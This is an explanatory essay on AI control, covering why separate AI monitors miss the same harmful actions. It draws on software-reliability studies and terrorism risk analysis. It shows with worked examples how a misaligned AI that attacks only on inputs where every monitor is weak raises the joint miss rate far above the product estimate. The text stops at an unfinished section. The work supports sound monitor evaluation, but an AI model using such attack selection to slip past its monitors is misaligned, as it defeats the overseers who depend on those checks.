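# How an attacker's choice of when to attack makes AI monitors fail together

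## Monitors, joint misses and why separate errors are rarely independent

AI systems now run commands, edit files, send messages and place orders during long tasks with little supervision. A monitor, which may be another model, a set of rules or a person, reads each action the system proposes and either flags it or lets it pass. A flag stops the action, at least until someone has looked into it.

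Any monitor will miss some harmful actions, so a developer may add a second one, preferably one that works differently. For example, it might use both a list of forbidden commands and a language model from another company. If a single flag is enough to stop an action, a harmful action gets through only if every monitor misses it. The usual calculation makes this look very unlikely because it assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. They rarely are, and the calculation can be especially wrong when an attacker chooses when to act.

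An attack here is an action that the AI system, or someone steering it, intends to be harmful. A miss is a monitor's failure to flag an attack, and a joint miss is an attack that every monitor in the set fails to flag. A false alarm is a flag on a harmless action. An opportunity is a task or input on which the AI system could attempt an attack. A coding assistant that handles a thousand requests a day has up to a thousand opportunities a day, and it may attack on very few of them. Researchers test monitors in control experiments, where a red team (people whose job is to attack a system) acts as a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend. The red team tries to cause harm despite a set of safeguards.

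Developers limit the number of monitors they use partly because of false alarms. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) discusses the same trade-off for intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for signs of a break-in. If an alarm from any one detector is enough to flag an attack, an extra detector may increase the share of attacks caught and cannot reduce it, but it also adds running costs and false alarms. A developer therefore needs to know how much protection a second monitor adds.

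### The product estimate

Suppose monitors A and B each miss one attack in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives the product estimate, which is one joint miss in a million attacks. Let Q_A be A's random-input miss rate, its average probability of missing an attack when attacks fall on opportunities at random, and let Q_B be the same for B. The product estimate of the joint miss rate is then Q_A·Q_B.

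The product estimate, which multiplies the failure rates of separate systems as if they failed independently, is appealing largely because it reduces the testing needed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, a tester must see about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. For once in 10,000, the number is 46,000. By the same rule, directly demonstrating a rate of one failure in a million would take about 4.6 million tests without a failure. Anyone who trusts the product estimate can instead test each of two systems 4,600 times and multiply their failure rates. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, describe a version that needs even less testing, in which three systems that each fail once in 100 demands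 would together fail once in a million.

The product estimate saves tests only by assuming that the failures are independent, which means that learning of one failure does not change the probability of the other. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at very low failure rates, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. In the example, someone who wants to know whether joint failures really occur once in a million demands has to run enough demands to observe some, and those are the tests that the product estimate was meant to avoid.

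Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer wins. Because the teams worked separately, many people assumed that their programs would fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the early literature used the word "independent" for the teams, the programs and the failures, although only independence of failures has a formal definition. The same confusion is possible with monitors, since two models trained by different companies in complete isolation may still miss the same attacks.

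### The miss function and the covariance term

The product estimate goes wrong because some attacks are harder to spot than others, and the same attacks are often hard for different monitors. The miss function θ_A(x) is the probability that monitor A misses an attack made on input x. For a language model that samples its answers, θ_A(x) might be 0.3, meaning the model would miss the attack in about 30 of 100 readings of the same case. A fixed rule either catches the attack on x or doesn't, so θ_A(x) is either 0 or 1. The algebra is the same for both kinds of monitor.

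Now assume that once x is fixed, the two monitors' misses are independent. For two fixed rules this is automatically true, because nothing uncertain remains. For models and people it requires that neither sees the other's verdict and that no outside circumstance sways both of them. Littlewood and Strigini deal with shared circumstances, such as heavy traffic on a network, by counting them as part of the description of x. The assumption is therefore milder than it looks. Under it, the probability that both monitors miss an attack on x is a simple product:

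P(both miss, given x) = θ_A(x)·θ_B(x)

Next let the input vary. Write P(x) for the probability that the attack falls on x. Each monitor's overall miss rate is the average of its miss function, with every input weighted by how likely it is:

Q_A = Σ P(x)·θ_A(x) and Q_B = Σ P(x)·θ_B(x)

The joint miss rate is the average of the products, with the same weights:

P(both miss) = Σ P(x)·θ_A(x)·θ_B(x)

The product estimate, by contrast, takes the two averages first and multiplies afterwards. To find the difference, write each miss function as its average plus a deviation, so that θ_A(x) = Q_A + d_A(x) and θ_B(x) = Q_B + d_B(x). A positive deviation marks an input on which the monitor does worse than usual. Multiplying out gives four terms:

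θ_A(x)·θ_B(x) = Q_A·Q_B + Q_A·d_B(x) + Q_B·d_A(x) + d_A(x)·d_B(x)

Now average over the inputs. The first term is a constant and stays as it is. The two middle terms vanish, since deviations from an average themselves average to zero. The last term is the average product of the deviations, which is the definition of the covariance of the two functions. Hence:

P(both miss) = Q_A·Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

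The covariance is positive when A and B tend to do worse than their own averages on the same inputs. It is zero when their miss rates across inputs have no linear relation, and only then is the product estimate right. If each monitor misses one attack in 1,000, the product is one in a million, and a covariance of one in 100,000 makes the true joint miss rate eleven times as high. Littlewood and Strigini report that the covariance was far larger than the product in some experiments on software.

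Misses by monitors A and B can be independent on every single input x and still not be independent overall. An observer who knows x learns nothing about B from a miss by A. But if the observer doesn't know x, a miss by A is evidence that x was probably a hard input, which gives the observer reason to expect B to miss it too.

Every attack that both monitors miss counts toward each monitor's own miss rate, so the joint miss rate can never exceed the lower of the two. At worst, the second monitor adds false alarms and catches no attacks that the first misses.

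### One shared miss function, or two different ones

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the case in which both members of a pair have the same function. They were writing about programs, and for them θ(x) was the proportion of all the programmers who might have taken on the job whose program would fail on x. Draw two programmers at random, keep them apart, and their programs are as independently made as anyone could wish. Both nonetheless come with the same θ. The covariance of a function with itself is its variance, so the formula becomes:

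P(both miss) = Q² + var(θ)

The variance of θ is never negative, and it is zero only if θ has the same value on every input that can occur. Independence therefore requires all inputs to be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee point out that anyone who uses the independence model implicitly assumes this, and they think the assumption is unlikely to hold in most applications.

Two coins can illustrate how a shared condition makes separate outcomes dependent. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. The two conditions are equally likely, and the same one always applies to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

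The gap is small there because the difficulty varies little, but it can be very large when failures are rare and concentrated. Littlewood and colleagues construct a case with five possible demands, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. On the other four, the probability of failure ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands, and a pair fails together on 0.37%. Multiplying the individual failure rates gives an estimate of 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of about 110. More generally, if both monitors miss only within the same fraction p of inputs, and each is equally likely to miss any input within it, the true joint miss rate is 1/p times the product of their individual miss rates. The estimate can therefore be far too low even when the average miss rate is low, and it gets worse as the misses are concentrated on fewer inputs.

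Two copies of one language model with the same instructions are the monitors that come closest to the Eckhardt-Lee case. Random sampling can make their verdicts differ on a given input, but both have the same miss function.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two functions to differ. The teams use different methods, perhaps different languages or ways of testing, so what is hard for one team may be easy for the other. The covariance can then be positive, zero or negative. It is negative when each version tends to be strong where the other is weak, and the pair then fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

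When two monitors have different functions θ_A and θ_B, the joint miss rate of an A-B pair is at most the average of the rates for an A-A pair and a B-B pair, because the square of θ_A(x) − θ_B(x) cannot be negative. Littlewood and colleagues think nobody could justify going further and assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They note that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in one set of experimental data and a negative one in another, but that the negative case was rather contrived. It seems defensible to say that forced differences can lower the covariance, but someone has to measure by how much.

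### An example with two monitors

Suppose that each of two monitors is weak on 10% of inputs, where it misses 80% of attacks, and strong on the remaining 90%, where it misses 5%. Its random-input miss rate is

Q = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5%

The product estimate is 0.125 × 0.125, or 1.56%. If the two monitors are weak on the same inputs, however, the joint miss rate is

0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.066, or 6.6%

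The joint miss rate of 6.6% is more than four times the product estimate. The second monitor still helps, but it roughly halves the miss rate from 12.5%, whereas the product estimate implied an eightfold reduction.

A jointly weak input is one on which every monitor is likely to miss an attack. In this example, such inputs make up a tenth of all inputs but produce about 97% of the joint misses. If monitor A misses an attack, the probability that the input was jointly weak rises from 10% to 64%, so the probability that monitor B also misses it rises from 12.5% to 53%.

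The weak inputs need not coincide. With everything else unchanged, the joint miss rate depends on how far they overlap:

| Share of inputs on which both monitors are weak | Covariance (percentage points) | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.56 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 0 | 1.6% |
| 5% | +2.25 | 3.8% |
| 10% | +5.06 | 6.6% |

The product estimate is exactly right in the second row, where the overlap is 1%. If the weak tenth of one monitor were unrelated to the weak tenth of the other, they would overlap on a tenth of a tenth, or 1%. Each monitor on its own has a miss rate of 12.5% in every row, so separate testing, however extensive, cannot distinguish the first row from the last if it yields only the two averages.

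Real miss functions are less tidy, and nobody can measure one input by input. Littlewood and Strigini propose sorting attacks into types and estimating each detector's miss rate for each type. If at least one of the two detectors has a practically constant miss probability within a type, the covariance within that type disappears, and the joint miss rate for the type is the product of the two rates. The overall joint miss rate is then the sum of these products, each weighted by how common the type is. The 6.6% above was calculated this way, with two types. Littlewood and Strigini also observe that published evaluations of intrusion detectors often gave only an average over all attacks, which is not enough for this calculation.

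### Coincident failures in separately written programs

Programs are a convenient way to test whether this kind of dependence arises in practice. Many people can write a program to the same specification, and a computer can run a million tests, checking each program's answers against those of a reference program. A program's failure on an input corresponds to a monitor's miss.

In the classic 1986 experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference book but were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted, with a different set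 for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program counted as failing on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of the reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment and its successors, calculates that independent errors would have produced joint failures on about 127 tests. The actual number is roughly ten times that, and about 100 standard deviations above it.

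Knight and Leveson traced some of the coincident failures to particular mistakes. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second possibility. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several with others. This fits the idea that the difficulty lies more in the input than in the programmer. Knight and Leveson had tested only one application, with fairly short programs, and they said that the result might or might not extend to others.

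Language models have since made the experiment easier to repeat, because they can write the programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five coding agents running 23 models between them, and asked each combination for one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance test, and 27 of those never failed in a million random tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 115.

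That ratio, a little under four, probably understates the dependence. One very poor version failed 10,469 times, and a rough calculation from the published counts suggests that chance overlaps with it account for about three quarters of the 115. Within each language the excess was much larger, from about 17 times the prediction in Python to 155 times in Pascal. Pairwise comparisons may show the dependence more clearly. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of versions from different coding agents in which both versions failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the failures came from two conditions that ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which the task called for. The two circles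 differ greatly for a long, flat triangle, so versions from different vendors and in different languages failed together on such triangles.

Redundancy improved average reliability in both experiments. Littlewood and colleagues report that in the Knight-Leveson data the average group of three programs, deciding by majority, was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, though some groups did worse than some single programs. In the newer data the mean number of failures per million fell from 387 for one version to 131 for three, and more than two thirds of possible groups of three never failed. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

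A second experiment with language models is closer to the arrangement in which one flag from either of two monitors is enough, because it counts a pair as failing only when both members fail. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) collected programs from 14 models for three programming-contest problems, along with thousands of programs that people had submitted to a contest website before such models were common. For each kind of pair, they calculated how many times less often the pair fails than a single program does. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 tests and their failures are independent, this factor is 10,000. On a problem about number sequences, the factor was 168 for pairs of human programs, 3,345 for pairs of model-written programs, and 6,342 for pairs with one of each.

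The model-written programs also fell short of independence, though by less than the human ones on this problem. On another of the three problems, the order was reversed. Among programs that fail once in 100,000 tests, where independence would give a factor of 100,000, the human pairs reached 212, the model pairs 119 and the mixed pairs 407. Mixing the two sources was the best choice in most comparisons, and in some subsets of the first problem the mixed pairs did better than independent programs would, which Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. The most extreme factors deserve little weight, because Almeida and colleagues warn that a single leftover fault can dominate the figures at very low failure rates. They call one factor of 2.9 million deceptive because nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

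They also approximated the miss functions by recording how often each group's programs failed on each test case. On the number-sequence problem, 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases were hard for people, whose programs failed on them about 43% of the time. Programs from the commercial models failed on the same cases about 2.5% of the time, but programs from models with freely available weights struggled on much the same cases as the human ones. Labels such as "human" and "model" are therefore a poor guide to how strongly the failures of two groups of programs covary.

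Writing a program and judging an action are different tasks, so the values of these factors don't carry over to monitors, though the pattern of shared errors probably does. Researchers have also measured shared errors among language models that act as judges.

### The distribution inside the formula

Every rate so far depends on P(x), the weight each input gets in the average. Knight and Leveson's weights came from a program that generated random radar data. Ron and colleagues drew inputs uniformly, and Almeida and colleagues weighted test cases equally, noting that a different distribution could lead to different gains. Eckhardt and Lee call these weights the usage distribution and assume that it stays the same from one input to the next. Littlewood and colleagues call it the demand profile and stress that a reliability measurement applies to a product in a particular environment. Test results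 predict failures in use only if each input is as frequent in the tests as it is in use.

For accidental failures this condition is demanding but reasonable. Nobody chooses a nuclear reactor's emergencies to exploit the faults in its protection software, and engineers can try to make their test cases resemble the emergencies they expect. For monitors, P(x) has to describe the inputs on which attacks actually occur. Testers normally take this distribution, called the attack profile, as given by whatever collection of attacks they have put together. Littlewood and Strigini mention almost in passing that attackers control the mix of attacks. Even a tester who knew both miss functions perfectly would need the attack profile to calculate the joint miss rate, because a different profile gives the same two monitors a different Q_A, Q_B and covariance.

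## How the choice of when to attack produces joint misses

Users usually decide which tasks a misaligned AI system receives. The system can only choose which of those tasks to use for an attack and which to carry out honestly. This choice, called attack selection, can greatly change the joint miss rate even when the monitors stay the same.

### From opportunities to attacks

So far P(x) has been the probability that an attack falls on input x. From here on it describes the stream of opportunities instead, so that P(x) is the probability that the next opportunity is x, whether or not anyone uses it for an attack. Let s(x) be the probability that the attacker attacks when the opportunity is x. The probability that the next opportunity is x and that the attacker uses it is then P(x)·s(x). Adding this up over all inputs gives the share of opportunities on which the attacker attacks:

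S = Σ P(x)·s(x)

Dividing by S gives the attack profile:

A(x) = P(x)·s(x) / S

The A stands for attack, not monitor A. The formula is Bayes' rule, and A(x) is the probability that the input was x, given that an attack took place.

The coding assistant has a thousand opportunities to attack each day. If ten of them are jointly weak, and the assistant attacks on half of those ten and on one in a thousand of the others, it makes about six attacks a day, five of them on jointly weak inputs. The ten jointly weak inputs are 1% of the opportunities but receive 83% of the attacks.

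If s(x) is the same for every input, it cancels out and the attack profile equals the stream of opportunities. A tester who scatters attacks at random over ordinary tasks is assuming this. Only the relative sizes of s(x) matter, so an attacker that halves s(x) everywhere attacks half as often with the same profile. (A choosy attacker does have to wait longer for each attack, which is a separate matter.)

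Statisticians know this formula from work on biased samples. *Sampling models for selective inference* (2025) traces it to R. A. Fisher's 1934 work on studies of albinism, where some observations were more likely than others to enter the data. If an observation enters with a probability that depends on its value, the recorded data follow the original distribution multiplied by that probability and rescaled. *Bandwidth Selection for Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2007) gives the same expression, including the constant that corresponds to S.

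People who don't know how their data were sampled typically end up with inconsistent estimators, according to *How to detect a biased sample using the Renyi divergence measure?* (2026). An inconsistent estimator does not settle on the true value, however much data it receives. Similarly, a developer who tests a monitor on a million random opportunities will know Q very precisely, but Q is the wrong number if the attacker chooses when to attack.

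The developer probably can't work out s(x) from data. *Sampling models for selective inference* calls inference with a fully unknown selection function ill-posed. The developer is somewhat better off because ordinary logs reveal P(x). *Bandwidth Selection for Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* notes that two or more overlapping samples are enough to identify both the selection function and the original distribution. But here one of the samples would have to be a representative collection of real attacks, including those that no monitor flagged, and developers are unlikely to have one.

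### What selection does to the joint miss rate

The joint miss rate under attack is an average over the attack profile:

J = Σ A(x)·θ_A(x)·θ_B(x)

Under attack, monitor A's miss rate is R_A = Σ A(x)·θ_A(x), and monitor B's is R_B. The covariance formula holds for any set of weights, so J equals R_A·R_B plus the covariance of the two miss functions, calculated with the weights A(x).

The ratio of J to the product estimate shows how far off that estimate is, and it splits into two factors:

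J / (Q_A·Q_B) = [R_A·R_B / (Q_A·Q_B)] × [J / (R_A·R_B)]

The bracket with R_A·R_B in the numerator is the miss-rate factor, which measures how much worse each monitor does by itself on the attacker's inputs than on random ones. The bracket with J in the numerator is the dependence factor, which measures whether the monitors tend to miss the same attacks. Among the attacks, misses are uncorrelated if the dependence factor is 1, positively correlated if it is above 1, and negatively correlated if it is below 1.

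The miss-rate factor has a simple explanation. Written out in full, R_A is the average of s(x)·θ_A(x) over all opportunities, divided by S. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

R_A = Q_A + cov(s, θ_A) / S

An attacker therefore raises monitor A's miss rate if and only if it tends to attack on inputs where A is weak. The attacker does not need to know why A is weak there, or even that A exists. Any habit that happens to steer its attacks toward those inputs is enough.

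A large miss-rate factor limits how large the dependence factor can be. Because J cannot exceed the lower of R_A and R_B, the dependence factor can't exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two. It can be as high as 8 if each monitor misses 12.5% of attacks, but at most 1.25 once the attacker has raised both miss rates to 80%.

### Threat and vulnerability in security risk analysis

Terrorism analysts have argued about this covariance between attacks and weaknesses since well before anyone monitored AI agents. FEMA's *Definition of Risk* teaches US emergency planners a widely used formula, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat is roughly the probability of an attack. Vulnerability is the probability that the protective systems fail if an attack comes, which for a monitor is its miss rate.

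Suppose there is one monitor and every missed attack does the same harm. Threat is then S, vulnerability measured on random inputs is Q_A, and their product is meant to be the share of opportunities that end in a missed attack. The true share is S·R_A, or

S·Q_A + cov(s, θ_A)

The product formula leaves out the second term. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised the formula for, among other things, not adjusting for correlations among its components. He also argued that analysts should model how an intelligent attacker pursues its goals with the information it has, rather than assign probabilities directly to its actions. For example, they could predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence.

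The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) reached much the same view. An intelligent adversary seeks out places where vulnerability and consequences are high, so risk is still a function of the three quantities but can't simply be their product.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, point out that the omitted correlations can also reverse the order in which the formula ranks risks. The same can happen with monitors. Suppose an even monitor misses 10% of attacks on every input, and a patchy monitor misses every attack on 5% of inputs and none elsewhere. The patchy monitor misses half as many attacks on random inputs. But an attacker that can recognise the 5% and attacks only on those inputs gets every attack past the patchy monitor and only 10% past the even one.

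In a companion article, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine an attacker with two possible plans, one with a 30% chance of success and the other with 60%. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose the 60% plan. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether that plan would work, it will use the plan only when it would succeed, which is 60% of the time, and otherwise fall back on the 30% plan. The better plan then succeeds every time the attacker tries it, and the overall chance of success rises from 60% to 72%, even though the defences have not changed.

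They also describe an attacker who waits to attack until the chance of success is at least p. They argue that the phrase "given that it occurs" obscures this rule. The probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, can't be calculated without knowing p. In the notation used here, s(x) is 1 where θ_A(x)·θ_B(x) is at least p, and 0 elsewhere.

The attack profile s(x) depends on the defences, so a developer who replaces monitor B changes s(x) as well as θ_B. The National Research Council warns that analyses tend to overstate what a defensive measure achieves if they ignore an attacker's ability to switch targets, although they may understate it if they ignore deterrence. Attacks aimed at the old pair of monitors may therefore be a poor guide to how the new pair will perform.

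Littlewood and Strigini, working from reliability research, noted in 2004 that attackers control the mix of attacks. They also observed that intruders may exploit a hole intensively once they find it, which makes later attacks a different process from the first. One of the open problems they listed was separating the effects of unknown attack profiles from those of unknown defects in the defender's system. Writing the profile as P(x)·s(x)/S partly does this, because the defects appear only in the miss functions and the uncertainty about the attacker appears only in s(x).

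### Attacks only where both monitors are weak

The two monitors from the earlier example, which miss 80% of attacks on their weak tenth of inputs and 5% on the rest, show how differently the two factors can behave. In the version where their weak inputs overlap only as much as expected by chance, on 1% of inputs, the product estimate of 1.56% is right for random attacks. A tester who used random attacks would correctly conclude that the monitors fail independently.

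Out of 10,000 opportunities, the monitors are on average:

| Monitors weak on the input | Opportunities | Probability that both miss an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 64% |
| Only A | 900 | 4% |
| Only B | 900 | 4% |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0.25% |

An attacker that requires at least an even chance of getting past both monitors will attack only on the 100 opportunities where both are weak. It gets past both on 64% of its attacks, which is 41 times the product estimate.

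Yet the misses are uncorrelated within those attacks. Monitor B misses 80% of the attacks that A misses and 80% of the attacks that A flags, so the dependence factor is 1. The whole increase comes from the miss-rate factor. Each monitor's miss rate rises from 12.5% to 80%, a factor of 6.4, so the miss-rate factor is 6.4 × 6.4, or about 41.

A developer could measure the correlation on random attacks and again on this attacker's attacks and get zero both times, even though the joint miss rate would be 1.56% on the random attacks and 64% on this attacker's.

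### Pooling chosen and random attacks

Most collections of attacks are probably more mixed than this. Suppose half the attacks are on jointly weak inputs and the other half fall at random. This might happen if there are two attackers, or if a tester has combined two sets of attacks in one file. A single attacker could produce the same profile by attacking on every jointly weak opportunity and on one in 101 of the others.

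The pooled joint miss rate is the average of 64% and 1.56%, or 32.8%. Each monitor's own miss rate is the average of 80% and 12.5%, or about 46%. If the misses were independent, the monitors would both miss the same attack 21.4% of the time, so the dependence factor is 32.8% divided by 21.4%, or 1.53.

To turn the covariance into a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1, one divides it by the product of the two standard deviations. For two monitors with the same miss rate R, this gives

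correlation = (J − R²) / [R·(1 − R)]

The correlation here is about +0.46, although it is zero within each half. It comes entirely from the difference in miss rates between the chosen half and the random half. A miss by A is evidence that the attack belongs to the chosen half, where B is also more likely to miss, so it raises the probability of a miss by B from 46% to 71%. The covariance is the square of half the gap between the two miss rates, 80% in the chosen half and 12.5% in the random half, so it would be zero if the rates were equal.

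Pooling can even make the less successful type of attack look like the more successful one, as an example from Brown and Cox shows. In their invented data, attacks of type 1 succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type 2 only 11%, which suggests that the defender should guard against type 1. But the data combine elite and ordinary attackers, and type 2 was more successful in both groups, at 91% against 50% for the elite and 10% against 5% for the others. Type 1 looks better in the total only because the elite almost always chose it. The attackers know which group they belong to, but a defender who has only the totals would guard against the wrong type of attack.

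### Attacks wherever at least one monitor is weak

If the attacker will instead accept a chance of success as low as 4%, it attacks on all 1,900 opportunities where at least one monitor is weak and skips the 8,100 where both are strong. Both monitors miss 7.2% of these attacks, which is 4.6 times the product estimate, even though the correlation between their misses is about −0.51.

The miss-rate factor now raises the number of joint misses, while the dependence factor lowers it. Each monitor misses 44.5% of the attacks, up from 12.5%, which makes the miss-rate factor 12.7. The dependence factor is only 0.36, because an attack that one monitor misses usually comes when the other is performing at its best. B misses only 16% of the attacks that A misses, but would have missed 67% of those that A flags.

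This negative correlation is an instance of Berkson's paradox, in which selecting cases that have at least one of two unrelated traits makes the traits look negatively correlated. Joseph Berkson described it in 1946 using hospital patients. Suppose two diseases are unrelated in the general population and either can put someone in hospital. A patient who doesn't have one of them must have been admitted for another reason, quite possibly the other disease. Among patients, having one disease therefore appears to protect against the other.

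In the monitor example, the attacker attacks on 900 opportunities where A is strong. B is weak on all of them, because the attacker skips opportunities where both monitors are strong. The attacker also attacks on 1,000 opportunities where A is weak, and B is weak on 100 of these, its usual rate of one in ten. Among the attacks, A's weakness is therefore a sign that B is probably strong, although across all 10,000 opportunities it is no evidence about B.

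Developers can create the same illusion through the way they collect data. Suppose they learn of an attack only if at least one monitor flags it. Out of 100 attacks on jointly weak inputs, about 64 get past both monitors, 16 get past A only, 16 get past B only, and 4 are flagged by both. The log of known attacks has 36 entries and no joint misses, and the correlation between the two monitors' misses in the log is −0.8. The monitors look almost perfectly complementary even though nearly two thirds of the attacks succeed, because the log leaves out every attack that both monitors miss.

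A red team that keeps only the attacks that beat at least one monitor has a similar problem, although its collection includes the joint misses. These two monitors' misses are uncorrelated on random attacks, but if the red team filters random attacks this way, the misses in its collection have a correlation of −0.875.

### In what sense selection creates correlation

The monitors and their weak inputs are the same in every row of this table, and only the attacker's choices differ:

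| Where the attacks fall | Each monitor's miss rate | Joint miss rate | Multiple of product estimate | Miss-rate factor | Dependence factor | Correlation of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.5% | 1.56% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only where both are weak | 80% | 64% | 41 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Half where both are weak, half at random | 46% | 32.8% | 21 | 13.7 | 1.53 | +0.46 |
| Wherever at least one is weak | 44.5% | 7.2% | 4.6 | 12.7 | 0.36 | −0.51 |

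Someone might object that selection changes only the miss rates and has nothing to do with correlation. The miss functions stay the same throughout, and the misses are independent given the input. In the row with the most severe selection, a developer who measured each monitor on the inputs the attacker chooses would find a miss rate of 80% for each, and multiplying the two would give the correct joint miss rate of 64%. The mistake was to use miss rates measured on other inputs. Calling this correlated failure could also lead people to look for a shared defect, such as the same training data, when the monitors in this example share no more weak inputs than chance would produce.

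According to this objection, the whole problem lies in the column of miss rates. That is true for someone who knows the attack profile, but the developer usually doesn't. For a developer who cannot tell which inputs the attacker chose, or whether it chose at all, the choice is a common cause, a single hidden event that makes both A and B more likely to miss.

A developer might think it equally likely that attacks fall at random and that the attacker waits for inputs on which both monitors are weak. This developer's probabilities for the next attack are those in the half-and-half row. The two monitors' misses then have a correlation of +0.46, though they would be uncorrelated for anyone who knew which kind of attacker it was. If both monitors miss that attack, the odds that the attacker is waiting for such inputs rise from even to 41 to 1, and the developer should give the following attack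 about a 62% chance of getting past both.

In Brown and Cox's terms, the attacker's information may form a finer partition than the defender's, meaning that the attacker can tell apart situations that look the same to the defender. The monitors are dependent relative to the defender's coarser view, just as they were earlier for an observer who did not know x.

Selection creates correlation between misses in a pool of differently chosen attacks, and for an observer who is unsure how the attacker chooses. Within the chosen attacks themselves, the correlation can be zero or negative. A developer who is certain that attacks fall at random also sees no correlation, but is wrong about the miss rates.

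A real shared weakness can disappear from the correlation in the same way. In the version of the example where the two monitors are weak on exactly the same 10% of inputs, random attacks give a dependence factor of 4.2 and a correlation of +0.46. If the attacker attacks only on those inputs, the dependence factor drops to 1, the correlation drops to zero, and the miss-rate factor becomes 41. Uncorrelated misses among chosen attacks are therefore no evidence that the monitors have different weaknesses.

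### Why the joint miss rate is the number to report

The correlation coefficient is a poor guide to how many attacks will get through, which is what a developer mainly wants to know. A correlation of +0.46 occurs with a joint miss rate of 6.6% when the monitors share all their weak inputs and attacks are random, but with a rate of 32.8% in the pooled example. A correlation of zero occurs with rates of both 1.56% and 64%. Choosing the arrangement with the lowest correlation would mean picking −0.51 over zero, which reduces joint misses only if the zero-correlation arrangement is the one with the 64% rate.

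The correlation coefficient can also make joint misses look more common than they are. Suppose 99% of the attacks in a test fall where both monitors are strong and 1% where both are weak. Both monitors miss only 0.89% of these attacks, well below the product estimate of 1.56%, because most of the attacks are easy to catch. But the correlation is about +0.10, which might suggest that the product estimate is too low.

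The correlation coefficient is undefined when both monitors miss every attack, the worst possible outcome, because their misses do not vary. Its value also depends on whether one correlates the misses or the miss functions, and a reader who sees only "the correlation" can't tell which was used. The covariance is the same for both, but the miss functions vary less, so their correlation is further from zero, at +0.82 in the pooled example and −0.90 where the attacker needs only one weak monitor.

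The joint miss rate has none of these problems. If 30% of attacks come from one source and 70% from another, the overall joint miss rate is the average of the two sources' joint miss rates, weighted by those shares. Correlations do not combine this way, as the half-and-half case showed. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one has to either evaluate the pair as a whole or evaluate each monitor separately and also find the covariance. Evaluating the pair directly gives the joint miss rate, which is the number that matters, without any need to interpret the covariance. The two factors still help explain why that rate is high.

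A joint miss rate must state the attack profile it refers to, and a developer may not be able to supply one. Brown and Cox doubt that a defender can assign a unique correct probability to the actions of someone who knows more than the defender does. Littlewood and Strigini see less of a problem. They argue that "deliberate" describes how a security failure comes about, and that the system's owner is still uncertain about what attackers will do next and needs probabilities to express that uncertainty.

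The disagreement may not matter much for reporting. A developer can calculate J for a stated rule of attack without claiming to know that the attacker follows it, and can repeat the calculation for several rules. For decisions, Brown and Cox similarly recommend listing the probability distributions consistent with what the defender knows and preparing for the worst of them. For the two monitors here, a developer might report a joint miss rate of 1.56% if attacks fall at random, 7.2% if the attacker looks for any weak monitor, and 64% if it waits until both are weak. The last figure is the maximum, since an average over attacked inputs can't exceed the highest value of θ_A(x)·θ_B(x).

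## How waiting, knowledge and the number of monitors change the effect

An attacker that waits for a good opportunity passes up most of its chances to attack but succeeds more often on the rest. Brown and Cox consider an attacker that strikes only when its chance of success reaches a set level. They note that patient attackers succeed more often on average but wait longer. They don't quantify this trade-off, but we can do so with two imaginary monitors.

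### What patience buys

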